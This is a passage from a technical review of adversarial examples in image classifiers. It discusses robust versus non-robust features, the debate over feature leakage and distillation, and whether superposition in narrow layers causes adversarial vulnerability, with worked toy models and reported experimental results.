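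They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with and without $\ell_2$-bounded PGD attacks.

| Training pictures and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
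| Non-robust dataset, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

Ordinary training on the changed data produced some robustness, so the data must play a part in vulnerability. The amount of robustness is less certain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the construction and measured 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 4/255, compared with 14.35% under PGD. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They also found that the robust datasets still contain non-robust features, which would explain much of the gap.

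### Learning from the perturbations alone

The better-known experiment uses adversarial examples as training data. Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training picture $x$ of class $y$, chose a target class $t$, and ran 100 steps of PGD with an $\ell_2$ bound of 0.5 so that an ordinary network classified the picture as $t$. They then labelled it $t$, though it still looks like class $y$ and a person would call the label a mistake. They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on clean pictures with correct labels.

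When they drew $t$ at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. On a subset of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine classes, it reached 87.9%.

In a harder version, $t$ was always the next class after $y$, so every picture of one class received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content of these pictures would learn the wrong labels and misclassify almost every clean test picture. The new network instead classified 43.7% of them correctly on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet subset. It must have learned features from the perturbations that also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class.

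This could explain transfer. If two networks learn the same faint patterns from the same kind of data, a perturbation that changes those patterns should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target pictures, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these pictures.

### Ten thousand weak features

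A model by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, shows how features can be useful together and fragile together. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input has one strong feature $x_1$, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak ones,

$$x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\;\sim\;\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1),$$

which are independent of one another once the label is given.

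Take $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.02$. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 50.8% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin. But the average $\bar x$ of all of them has mean $0.02\,y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. Its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so averaging gives

$$\Pr[\mathrm{sign}(\bar x)=y]=\Phi(2)\approx 97.7\%,$$

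where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Now let an attacker shift every weak feature by 0.04 against the label. That is one twenty-fifth of a feature's natural standard deviation, and nobody looking at one feature would notice it. The average now has mean $-0.02\,y$, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(-2)\approx 2.3\%$.

Adding the strong feature helps little. With $p=0.95$, the most accurate rule takes the sign of $400\,\bar x+2.94\,x_1$, where the weights come from the log-odds that each piece of evidence contributes. If $x_1$ enters this rule only through its sign, the rule is right 99.2% of the time on ordinary inputs and about 9.8% of the time after the same shift. A rule that uses $x_1$ alone is right 95% of the time in both conditions. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of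 at most $\delta p/(1-p)$ against shifts of $2\eta$ or more. For $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy.

Vulnerability does not require a large number of features. Ilyas and colleagues studied two classes with distributions $\mathcal N(y\mu,\Sigma)$, for which the best classifier is the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the coordinates are independent, coordinate $i$ has weight $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$, so a coordinate with a small mean can still have a large weight if its variance is small enough. Suppose one coordinate has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.02. Their weights are 1 and 250. A typical input of the positive class scores $1+25=26$, and lowering the second coordinate by 0.2 reduces the score to $-24$. The classifier is vulnerable because of a mismatch between two measures of distance.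 A change of 0.2 is small by the attacker's measure but equals ten standard deviations of that coordinate in the data.

Both models count against a strong form of the entanglement reading. Each feature has its own coordinate, so the input is already a factored code. A network that copied this code faithfully into its hidden layer would combine features only in its decision, yet it would be just as easy to attack. The ten thousand weak indicators of a single label are separate in the data, each with its own noise, and a network that kept only one would lose nearly all the accuracy that averaging provides. This weakens the objection that having so many indicators is itself a kind of fracture.

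Ignoring the weak features would therefore improve robustness, but separating the features further would not. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training makes a linear classifier ignore the weak features when $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt d$. Adversarial training also drops non-robust features in toy models of superposition.

Whether the shifted inputs are adversarial examples depends on what determines the true class. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, objected that the shift does not produce proper adversarial examples under their definition. After a shift of $2\eta$, the weak features have exactly the distribution they have in the other class, so the input has probably changed class according to the data distribution, although a person who sees only $x_1$ would say it has not. The usual definition relies on human judgment,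 so the model describes real adversarial examples only if people cannot see the weak features.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is less well established than the vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that test images of different classes in standard datasets lie far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for a distribution but ordinary training finds a fragile one.

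### Leakage and copying

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. According to the overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two of the commenters began as sceptics, and both reproduced the paper's wrong-label experiment. The interpretation of the experiment remained in dispute.

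The perturbations might contain weakened versions of robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. Random relabelling makes the feature useless for predicting the new label, but an attack towards "cat" raises it slightly and an attack towards "dog" lowers it, and a network could learn from this small difference. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh measured this leakage by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With random targets, the classifier reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for the ImageNet subset; the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%.) Since the classifier was linear, the true leakage could be larger. With fixed targets, it reached only 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing, because robust features there predict the wrong class. The 43.7% result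 with fixed targets is therefore much better evidence than the 63.3% result with random targets.

Another worry was that the new network had copied the old one. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, kept the 18,768 training pictures that it misclassified, and labelled them with its mistakes. A fresh network trained on these unperturbed, entirely mislabelled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace also taught a network to read handwritten digits, with 91.04% accuracy, from pictures of clothing labelled by a digit classifier. A third demonstration used 32 random points with random labels, so there was no real pattern to find. A network trained only on adversarial versions of the points, with the labels the first network gave them, got 23 of the original 32 right. Wallace concluded that a trained network's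 labels carry information about that network, and that training on them can transfer this information to a new network without perturbations, a process known as distillation.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they accepted the description but not the criticism. If a half-trained network labels green pictures as frogs, a new network trained on those mistakes learns to associate green with frogs, and this works on new pictures only because green really is correlated with frogs. They also pointed out that the new network does not automatically copy the old one, since another commenter had built adversarial examples that match the old network's labels, yet a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the original task.

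### Perturbations without usable signal

That commenter was Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran attacked a network $f$ while requiring ten other networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, trained on the same data from different random weights, to keep the correct answer. The attack minimises

$$L(f,x,y_{\text{targ}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255, these perturbations fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD. But they fooled a freshly trained eleventh network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When used as training data with fixed targets, they gave 2.5% accuracy on clean images, compared with 23.7% for PGD. The perturbations therefore seem to exploit weaknesses specific to $f$.

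Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features in the data. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the pictures have the wrong label. A linear classifier can solve the task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted the wrong labels too, a change of 0.01 could fool it on almost every test picture. The same network was still robust after one pass through the data.

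Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that many do and that these would remain even if other faults were fixed. They added that their account of transfer allows for perturbations that neither transfer to other networks nor teach a new network anything useful. The reply is fair, but it is a large concession, because finding an adversarial example does not by itself show whether it exploits real signal or an accident of one network. The replication also only partly supports a smaller claim by Engstrom and colleagues, that networks trained on the fixed-target pictures prefer the non-robust features to the visible ones. Nakkiran's network did so under $\ell_2$ attacks, with 33.2% accuracy on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones, but under $\ell_\infty$ attacks it preferred the visible features, with 23.7%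 on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones.

Crawford and colleagues have since tried to measure the proportions. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random initial weights and compared the copies' average output before and after the attack. If the average output changes about as much as it would between clean images of the two classes, the attack has altered features that all the copies use. If it barely changes, they call the example an adversarial bug.

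Crawford and colleagues also applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training to adversarial images. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples built by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the network returned to the correct label. Small perturbations were more often bugs, while larger ones mostly altered shared features. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well but were fooled once the perturbation was large enough to change predictive features. The measure counts a feature as real only if separately trained copies of the network share it, so a genuine pattern learned by just one network would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

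### What the definition lets in

Nakkiran called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, one can define a function that matches it on every image that occurs but takes the opposite value on nearby inputs that never occur. This function meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though nothing in the data is fragile.

Goh found a milder version that is directly relevant to entanglement. Let $r$ be a robust feature equal to the label $y$, and let $u$ be a pattern unrelated to the label that varies by only about 0.01 between pictures. The feature $r+30u$ almost always has the same sign as the label, since $30u$ is usually around 0.3. An attacker who can shift $u$ by 0.1 changes the sum by 3 and reverses its sign. The feature is fragile only because it mixes the useless $u$ into $r$, so a network that read $r$ separately would be safe from this attack.

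The entanglement reading predicts this kind of contamination, but contamination cannot explain the fixed-target result. An attack on $r+30u$ changes $u$ but barely changes $r$. A new network could then learn $u$, which is useless on clean pictures, or learn $r$ with the wrong label. It would not classify clean pictures correctly in either case. Goh and the original authors agree on this, and also that nobody has a definition that separates contaminated features from truly predictive fragile ones. Contamination could still cause some of the adversarial examples that don't transfer.

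### Other training objectives

Li and colleagues questioned whether a pattern that helps with only one kind of training should count as a real feature. They built robust and non-robust datasets from supervised networks and used each to train networks by three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered versions of one picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise. They then fitted a linear readout using the labels and tested it on ordinary pictures. To compare the methods, they divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy after training on ordinary pictures.

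On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the three methods and supervised training was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratio for the non-robust dataset was 0.645 under supervised training but 0.074 under contrastive learning. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

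The low ratios have another possible explanation. In the non-robust dataset, the informative pattern lies faintly over a picture of something else. A method that trains without labels isn't rewarded for preserving the pattern and may discard it before the readout is trained. The low ratios would then show that such methods ignore the pattern, which could still be in the data. The networks of Ilyas and colleagues did use it to classify new, unaltered pictures. The transfer result is harder to dismiss. Changing the training objective, while keeping the same data and architecture, changed which perturbations worked. The data may supply fragile features, but training determines which of them enter the representation. This lends some support to the first premise, that the failures come from the representation.

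### Are robust and non-robust features entangled?

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, robust and non-robust features are independent given the label, but this may not hold for photographs. A non-robust feature might respond to a dataset artefact unrelated to what people see, or to a small piece of a visible pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) describe the second kind as entangled with the robust feature for the whole dog, and they devised a test for this entanglement.

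Springer and colleagues trained a classifier on adversarial examples with random target labels, so that it should learn only non-robust features. They then tested it on images rebuilt from a robust network's activations, in which only robust features should be informative. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifier would do no better than chance. With a robust network trained at $\varepsilon=1/2$, it scored 23.4% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 28.6% on nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11.1%. To control for leakage, they repeated the test with fixed targets, which should push accuracy below chance if robust features have any influence. Accuracy was still 14.3% on CIFAR-10 and 24.4% on ImageNet. They argue that only entangled features can explain above-chance accuracy in this control.

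Of the experiments on non-robust features, this one bears most directly on the second premise, that the representation mixes variables people would separate. The effect is small on CIFAR-10, though, where the control scored between 11.1% and 14.3% depending on how robust the source network was. The inference also assumes that the rebuilt test pictures contain no useful non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues found such features in training sets rebuilt by the same kind of procedure. If the test pictures contain them too, a classifier could use them to beat chance even without entanglement.

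"Entanglement" also has a different meaning here from any of the four senses. Springer and colleagues compared how separate networks respond to pictures, and did not measure whether directions overlap inside one network. If every dog has a nose with a certain texture, texture and shape occur together in the world, but a network could encode them along perpendicular directions and still produce these results. The experiment is evidence that some fragile features are parts of meaningful patterns, but it does not show how a network stores those features.

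The features that networks share most seem to be slightly robust rather than the most fragile, which qualifies the explanation of transfer. Springer and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 test pictures from other networks and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on them. It classified 58.3% correctly when the source was another ordinary network and 79.9% when the source was slightly robust ($\varepsilon=1/16$). Attacks computed on slightly robust networks also transferred better, especially attacks aimed at a particular wrong class.

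### Fragile features on unattacked pictures

If non-robust features are real signal, they should raise accuracy on ordinary inputs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) studied five medical tasks in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. Networks trained only on relabelled adversarial examples reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. The target labels were random, so leakage of robust features may account for part of this accuracy.

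They also compared ordinary with adversarially trained networks. On the tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised average accuracy on images altered by blur, noise, compression and similar corruptions from 24.89% to 45.78%. On retinal scans, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.90% to 72.60% and raised average accuracy under corruption from 27.72% to 60.90%. Adversarially trained networks did better under corruption in four of the five tasks. Adversarial training thus reduced both vulnerability to attack and failure under corruption, as one would expect if the two had a common cause. But blur and noise act directly on faint patterns, so they do not test whether a network relies on a visible cue such as grass. The experiment also did not measure mixing.

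Fragile features can also mislead a network on unaltered pictures. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 of them, and only the robust network was right on 2,140. They call these 2,140 pictures jammed because they think fine detail misleads the ordinary network on them. When they filtered out the high spatial frequencies, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of the jammed pictures correctly.

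Some recovery was bound to occur, because accuracy on the jammed pictures was zero by construction and could only rise. Cropping 2% from the edges took about a third of the pictures out of the jammed set, but a similar number of others entered it. One would expect this if many jammed pictures lie close to a decision boundary, where almost any small alteration changes which pictures the network gets wrong.

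A grafting test is more informative about mixing. Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail of jammed pictures onto other pictures that both networks classified correctly. The ordinary network gave the hybrid the jammed picture's wrong label only 0.17% of the time, although reassembling a jammed picture from its own parts preserved the error 99.9% of the time. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a weak feature adds the same amount to the score whatever the other features are. Here the effect of fine detail seems to depend on the coarse layout beneath it, which would mean the network does not treat the two as separate contributions. The test cannot establish this firmly, because a cue that added a small fixed amount to the score would also fail to change the label of a picture the network already classified confidently.

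## Superposition as a mechanism for adversarial examples

Fragile patterns in the data explain many adversarial examples, and in the simplest models they do so without any mixing of features inside the network. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, could produce others. When feature directions overlap, an attacker can alter the reading of one feature by changing unrelated features. In small networks with known features, researchers can calculate the best such attack exactly, then remove the overlap to test whether the attack still works. They cannot yet do this for all the features of a large network, where the evidence is indirect and partly contradictory.

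### The best attack on a narrow layer

Consider a network that receives $k$ numbers, where $x_i$ is the evidence for class $i$ and the true class is the one with the most evidence. The network gives each class a direction $w_i$ of length 1 in a hidden layer of $m$ dimensions. It adds these directions together, each multiplied by its evidence:

$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{k}x_i\,w_i=Wx .$$

The readout then scores each class by how far $h$ extends along that class's direction, $z_i=w_i\cdot h$, and picks the highest score. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) gave small networks a task of this kind, with several inputs contributing evidence for each class. Their revised version, presented at ICML in 2026, adds more controls and image classifiers.

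An attacker who wants to replace the source class $s$ with the target class $t$ needs to raise $z_t-z_s$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by

$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot W\delta=\delta\cdot W^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

A dot product with a vector of fixed length is largest when the two vectors point the same way. The best perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ is therefore

$$\delta^{*}=\varepsilon\,\frac{W^{\top}(w_t-w_s)}{\|W^{\top}(w_t-w_s)\|},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \delta^{*}_i\propto w_i\cdot(w_t-w_s).$$

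If all the class directions are at right angles, $\delta^*_i$ is zero for every class except the source and the target, so the attacker can only lower the evidence for the source and raise the evidence for the target. If the directions overlap, the attacker also changes the evidence for a third class, raising it when that class's direction is closer to the target's than to the source's, and lowering it when it is closer to the source's.

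Suppose the $k$ directions spread evenly over the $m$ dimensions, meaning that $WW^{\top}=(k/m)I$, and the source and target directions are orthogonal. The best attack then changes $z_t-z_s$ by $\varepsilon\sqrt{2k/m}$, compared with $\varepsilon\sqrt2$ when every class has its own dimension. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the overlap gives a perturbation of the same length about 1.7 times the effect. A third of the perturbation's squared length goes to the source and target classes, and the rest goes to the other 88.

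### Four classes in two dimensions

Let four classes share two dimensions, with $w_1=(1,0)$, $w_2=(0,1)$, $w_3=(-1,0)$ and $w_4=(0,-1)$. Classes 1 and 3 have opposite directions, as do classes 2 and 4, and each pair is at right angles to the other. The hidden layer then holds

$$h=(x_1-x_3,\;x_2-x_4).$$

The input $(1.0,\,0.7,\,0.2,\,0.2)$ gives $h=(0.8,\,0.5)$. Class 1 scores 0.8 and class 2 scores 0.5, so the network correctly picks class 1. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the formula gives $W^{\top}(w_2-w_1)=(-1,\,1,\,1,\,-1)$. Adding 0.1 times this vector changes the input to $(0.9,\,0.8,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ and the hidden layer to $(0.6,\,0.7)$. Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now picks class 2.

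| Input | Evidence for classes 1 to 4 | Scores of classes 1 and 2 with two dimensions | Scores of classes 1 and 2 with four dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.7 |
| Altered | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.8 |

With four separate dimensions, each score equals the evidence for its class, and the same change does not alter the label. Putting the whole perturbation, which has length 0.2, into the first two numbers also fails, because each number moves by 0.141 and this reduces the gap between the scores by only 0.283 out of 0.3. A larger perturbation could change the label, but only by giving class 2 more evidence than class 1. That would also change the true class, so the result would not be an adversarial example.

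The two-dimensional network would also mislabel the input $(0.9,\,0.8,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ if it occurred naturally. Such combinations are rare in sparse data, but an attacker looks for them.

Half of the change in the score difference comes from classes 3 and 4, and the other half is real evidence for class 2. Gorton and Lewis use a similar point to reconcile superposition with the experiment in which networks learned from adversarial examples with wrong labels. They suggest that a new network can learn something true from the perturbations because they combine features that the old network used. In the four-class example, this could work when the wrong labels are random. It would probably fail when every input of class 1 gets the label "class 2", because the large visible evidence for class 1 would predict the label better than a small rise in the evidence for class 2. Networks did learn from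 fixed wrong labels like these, so superposition of visible features alone is not enough to explain that result.

### Experiments with known features

Stevinson and colleagues compared the attacks that PGD found with the formula for $\delta^*$. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations had a similarity of 0. The agreement persisted when they added a nonlinear step to the readout.

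The close match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the score difference, and PGD follows that gradient, so the formula and PGD should agree whether or not the class directions overlap.

Three controls tie the attacks to the overlap more firmly. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the networks learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any perturbation size tested. When the experimenters forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes left its inputs alone. They also varied the number of classes per dimension. In a layer of two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% with one class per dimension to 75.8% with two, 31.0% with three and 11.1% with four. In a layer of five dimensions it fell from 92.0% to 33.5% over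 the same range. (The errors at one class per dimension presumably come from perturbations that changed the true class.)

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had used a different task, in which the network must rebuild its whole input from the narrow layer:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a negative bias $b$ removes small amounts of interference. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of thirty others and has a bias of −0.2. If one of the others is fully active, it adds 0.1, which the bias removes. If an attacker raises all thirty by 0.1, each adds only 0.01, but together they add 0.3. This leaves 0.1 after the bias, so the feature appears to be active. Elhage and colleagues built such attacks from the known feature directions and limited their length to a tenth of the average input's length. Shi and colleagues report that vulnerability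 rose more than threefold as superposition formed.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks on data that ranged from fully dense, with every feature always active, to sparse, with each feature active a tenth of the time. Sparser data led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were easier to attack. When they built attacks the way Elhage and colleagues had, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With ordinary gradient attacks the trend was similar, except that vulnerability dipped where features settle into opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. One possible reason is that a feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so the attacker has few small contributions to add up.

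Sparsity changes more than superposition, which complicates the inference. The networks were trained on different data, and a network that represents more features also gives an attacker more features to exploit, whether or not those features overlap. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge the first problem but argue that it should work against their result, since sparser inputs leave fewer active units for an attack to pass through.

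Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse direction by training new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, at the same levels of sparsity as before. These networks were more robust and represented fewer features per dimension than the ordinary networks. In the pair they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust network. Sparsity cannot explain the difference because the data were equally sparse for both networks. But the experiment manipulated robustness and only observed superposition, so the result is compatible with adversarial training increasing robustness and reducing superposition through some other change.

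The robust networks also resisted attacks better than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others. If so, the amount of superposition alone cannot fully predict how vulnerable a network is.

### Transfer between networks

The formula for the best attack depends on the class directions only through their dot products, $w_i\cdot w_t$ and $w_i\cdot w_s$. Rotating all the directions together leaves every dot product unchanged. Two networks can therefore share no weights and still have the same best attack if their features overlap in the same pattern.

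Attacks don't necessarily transfer between networks that have the same layer width. In an example from Stevinson and colleagues, two networks place three classes in two dimensions, with $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_2=(0,1)$ in both. The third direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ in one network and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ in the other. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the third entry of $W^{\top}(w_2-w_1)$ is 0 in the first network and $-\sqrt2$ in the second. The best attack on the second network depends heavily on suppressing class 3, which does not help an attack on the first.

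Separately trained networks might still arrive at the same overlap pattern because training tends to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere little. Fewer arrangements satisfy this when the correlations in the data are stronger. Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on data with independent features, data where each feature of one class was active whenever its partner in another class was, and data where the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours tended to be active together. For 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the similarity of the overlap patterns between separately trained networks was 0.18 with independent features, 0.47 with paired features and 0.92 with the cycle. The share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% with independent features to 98% with the cycle.

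Shared fragile features in the data could also explain transfer. The toy networks partly separate the two explanations. With independent features, every network had to use the same evidence for the same classes, but attacks rarely transferred. Shared features were therefore not enough for transfer, and their arrangement in the networks also had to match. Differences in arrangement could also explain some perturbations that fool only the network they were made for, like those Nakkiran constructed.

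In image classifiers, the arrangement of classes seems to depend on which ones the network confuses. Vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 consistently placed similar classes, such as cat and dog, close together across random seeds. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on 14 million images, accuracy was close to 100%, the classes were about equally spaced, and their order varied from run to run. On the superposition account, attacks on the narrow layer should transfer less well between these pretrained networks.

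### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

In the revised paper, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the readout. With ten classes, only the widest layer has room for perpendicular class directions. For each attack, they compared two profiles over the eight classes that were neither source nor target. One profile describes how the attack shifts the narrow layer's activations relative to each class direction, and the other how it changes the pixels that bear on each class. If attacks exploit overlap between class directions at this layer, the two profiles should match. The table gives the correlation between them, along with the networks' accuracy, for PGD attacks that may change each pixel by up to 2 steps out of 255.

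| Width of the layer | Correlation between profiles | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under blur, noise and other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The correlation rises steadily as the layer narrows. The same happens in two other kinds of image network, ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer, and on CIFAR-100. The overlap between the class directions therefore seems to influence the form attacks take.

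However, accuracy under attack hardly changed. Stevinson and colleagues use this to reject the idea that a narrow layer simply makes the network weaker overall, because a weaker network should do worse under both attack and corruption, and only accuracy under corruption fell along with clean accuracy. The same figures are evidence against overlap at this layer being the main cause of vulnerability. Widening the layer until the classes no longer had to overlap raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of clean accuracy, accuracy under attack fell from 20% to about 15%. The attack may have been strong enough to hide a difference that a weaker one would reveal. Features may also overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control.

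The 2025 version had suggested the opposite. In that experiment, the researchers trained a transformer, froze it, and then trained only the narrow layer and the readout. Robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy fell as the layer narrowed. When they fed the original transformer the adversarial images made for the narrowed networks, its class scores shifted in a similar pattern, but without the compression the shift did not change the label. The results may conflict because freezing the transformer keeps the earlier layers fixed, whereas joint training lets them adapt to the width of the last one. If so, freezing isolates the effect of overlap better, while joint training is closer to how people normally train networks.

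### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis compared four ResNet18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training of increasing strength. They trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct the activations after each network's four main stages. With the number of active autoencoder features fixed at 8, 16 or 32, reconstruction error was lower for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other change that would lower the error.

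Shi and colleagues are less convinced, because nobody has tested what else might affect the measure. For instance, adversarial training could remove fine detail from the activations, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active on clean and attacked pictures. If attacks work by adding up small contributions from many overlapping features, the count should rise. Under PGD, it rose from 126 to 351 at the last stage and from 33 to 42 at the first. Under the one-step attack FGSM, the count at the last stage rose only from 126 to 128. A plotting error in the first version of the paper had exaggerated the differences.

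The rise under PGD fits the hypothesis, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may need more features to describe any unfamiliar activation. Testing unusual, non-adversarial images would help separate the two explanations. If the FGSM attacks succeeded as often as one-step attacks on ordinary networks usually do, the FGSM result also shows that an attack can change the input in a harmful direction without activating many more features at the last stage.

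Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and could be the main one, though they cannot say how much it contributes in real networks.

### Vulnerability without superposition

The 2025 version of the paper by Stevinson and colleagues includes a network that is vulnerable even though its features do not overlap. The network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number $P$. Each number enters as a list of $P$ entries, with a 1 in the position for that number and zeros elsewhere. The network learns to convert a number $a$ into $\sin(\omega a)$ and $\cos(\omega a)$ for a few frequencies $\omega$, and combines them with the angle-addition formulas. These sines and cosines have perpendicular directions in the hidden layer, and the network gets every sum right.

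An attacker can still mislead the network by adding a small wave to its input list. If a feature computes $\sum_j x_j\sin(\omega j)$, the attacker adds $c\,\sin(\omega j)$ to each entry $j$. This perturbation has length $c\sqrt{P/2}$ and changes the feature's value by $cP/2$, which is $\sqrt{P/2}$ times its length. With $P=100$ and a perturbation of length 0.2, the value changes by 1.4, although on real inputs it only ranges from −1 to 1. The many tiny changes add up because each feature depends on every entry of the input, and this can happen even when no features overlap.

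The attacks that PGD found had the same frequencies the network had learned, and none of them worked on networks that had learned different frequencies. Stevinson and colleagues also built attacks by hand from waves of the right frequencies. For the sum 0 + 0, a wave of size 0.22 was enough to change the answer, compared with 0.17 for PGD and 0.97 for changing a single entry. After training that guarantees correct answers within a fixed perturbation size, attacks had to be larger, but they still exploited the same frequencies.

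The example treats a list with a hundred small non-zero entries as equivalent to the nearest valid list. One could object that such a list does not represent a number, so there is no true answer for the network to get wrong. But the example agrees with an older observation that does not depend on this assumption. Linear classifiers acting directly on pixels also have adversarial examples, so superposition is not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

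Another objection concerns the shape of real networks. If narrow layers force more superposition, and superposition makes networks vulnerable, then deep, narrow networks should be easier to attack than shallow, wide ones of the same size and accuracy. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. Defenders of the superposition account reply that this prediction doesn't follow from it, because two networks that learn the same features with the same total number of neurons may have similar amounts of superposition however the neurons are arranged. Critics answer that if each layer has to pass on a given amount of information about the input, a narrow layer must pack more of it into each neuron.

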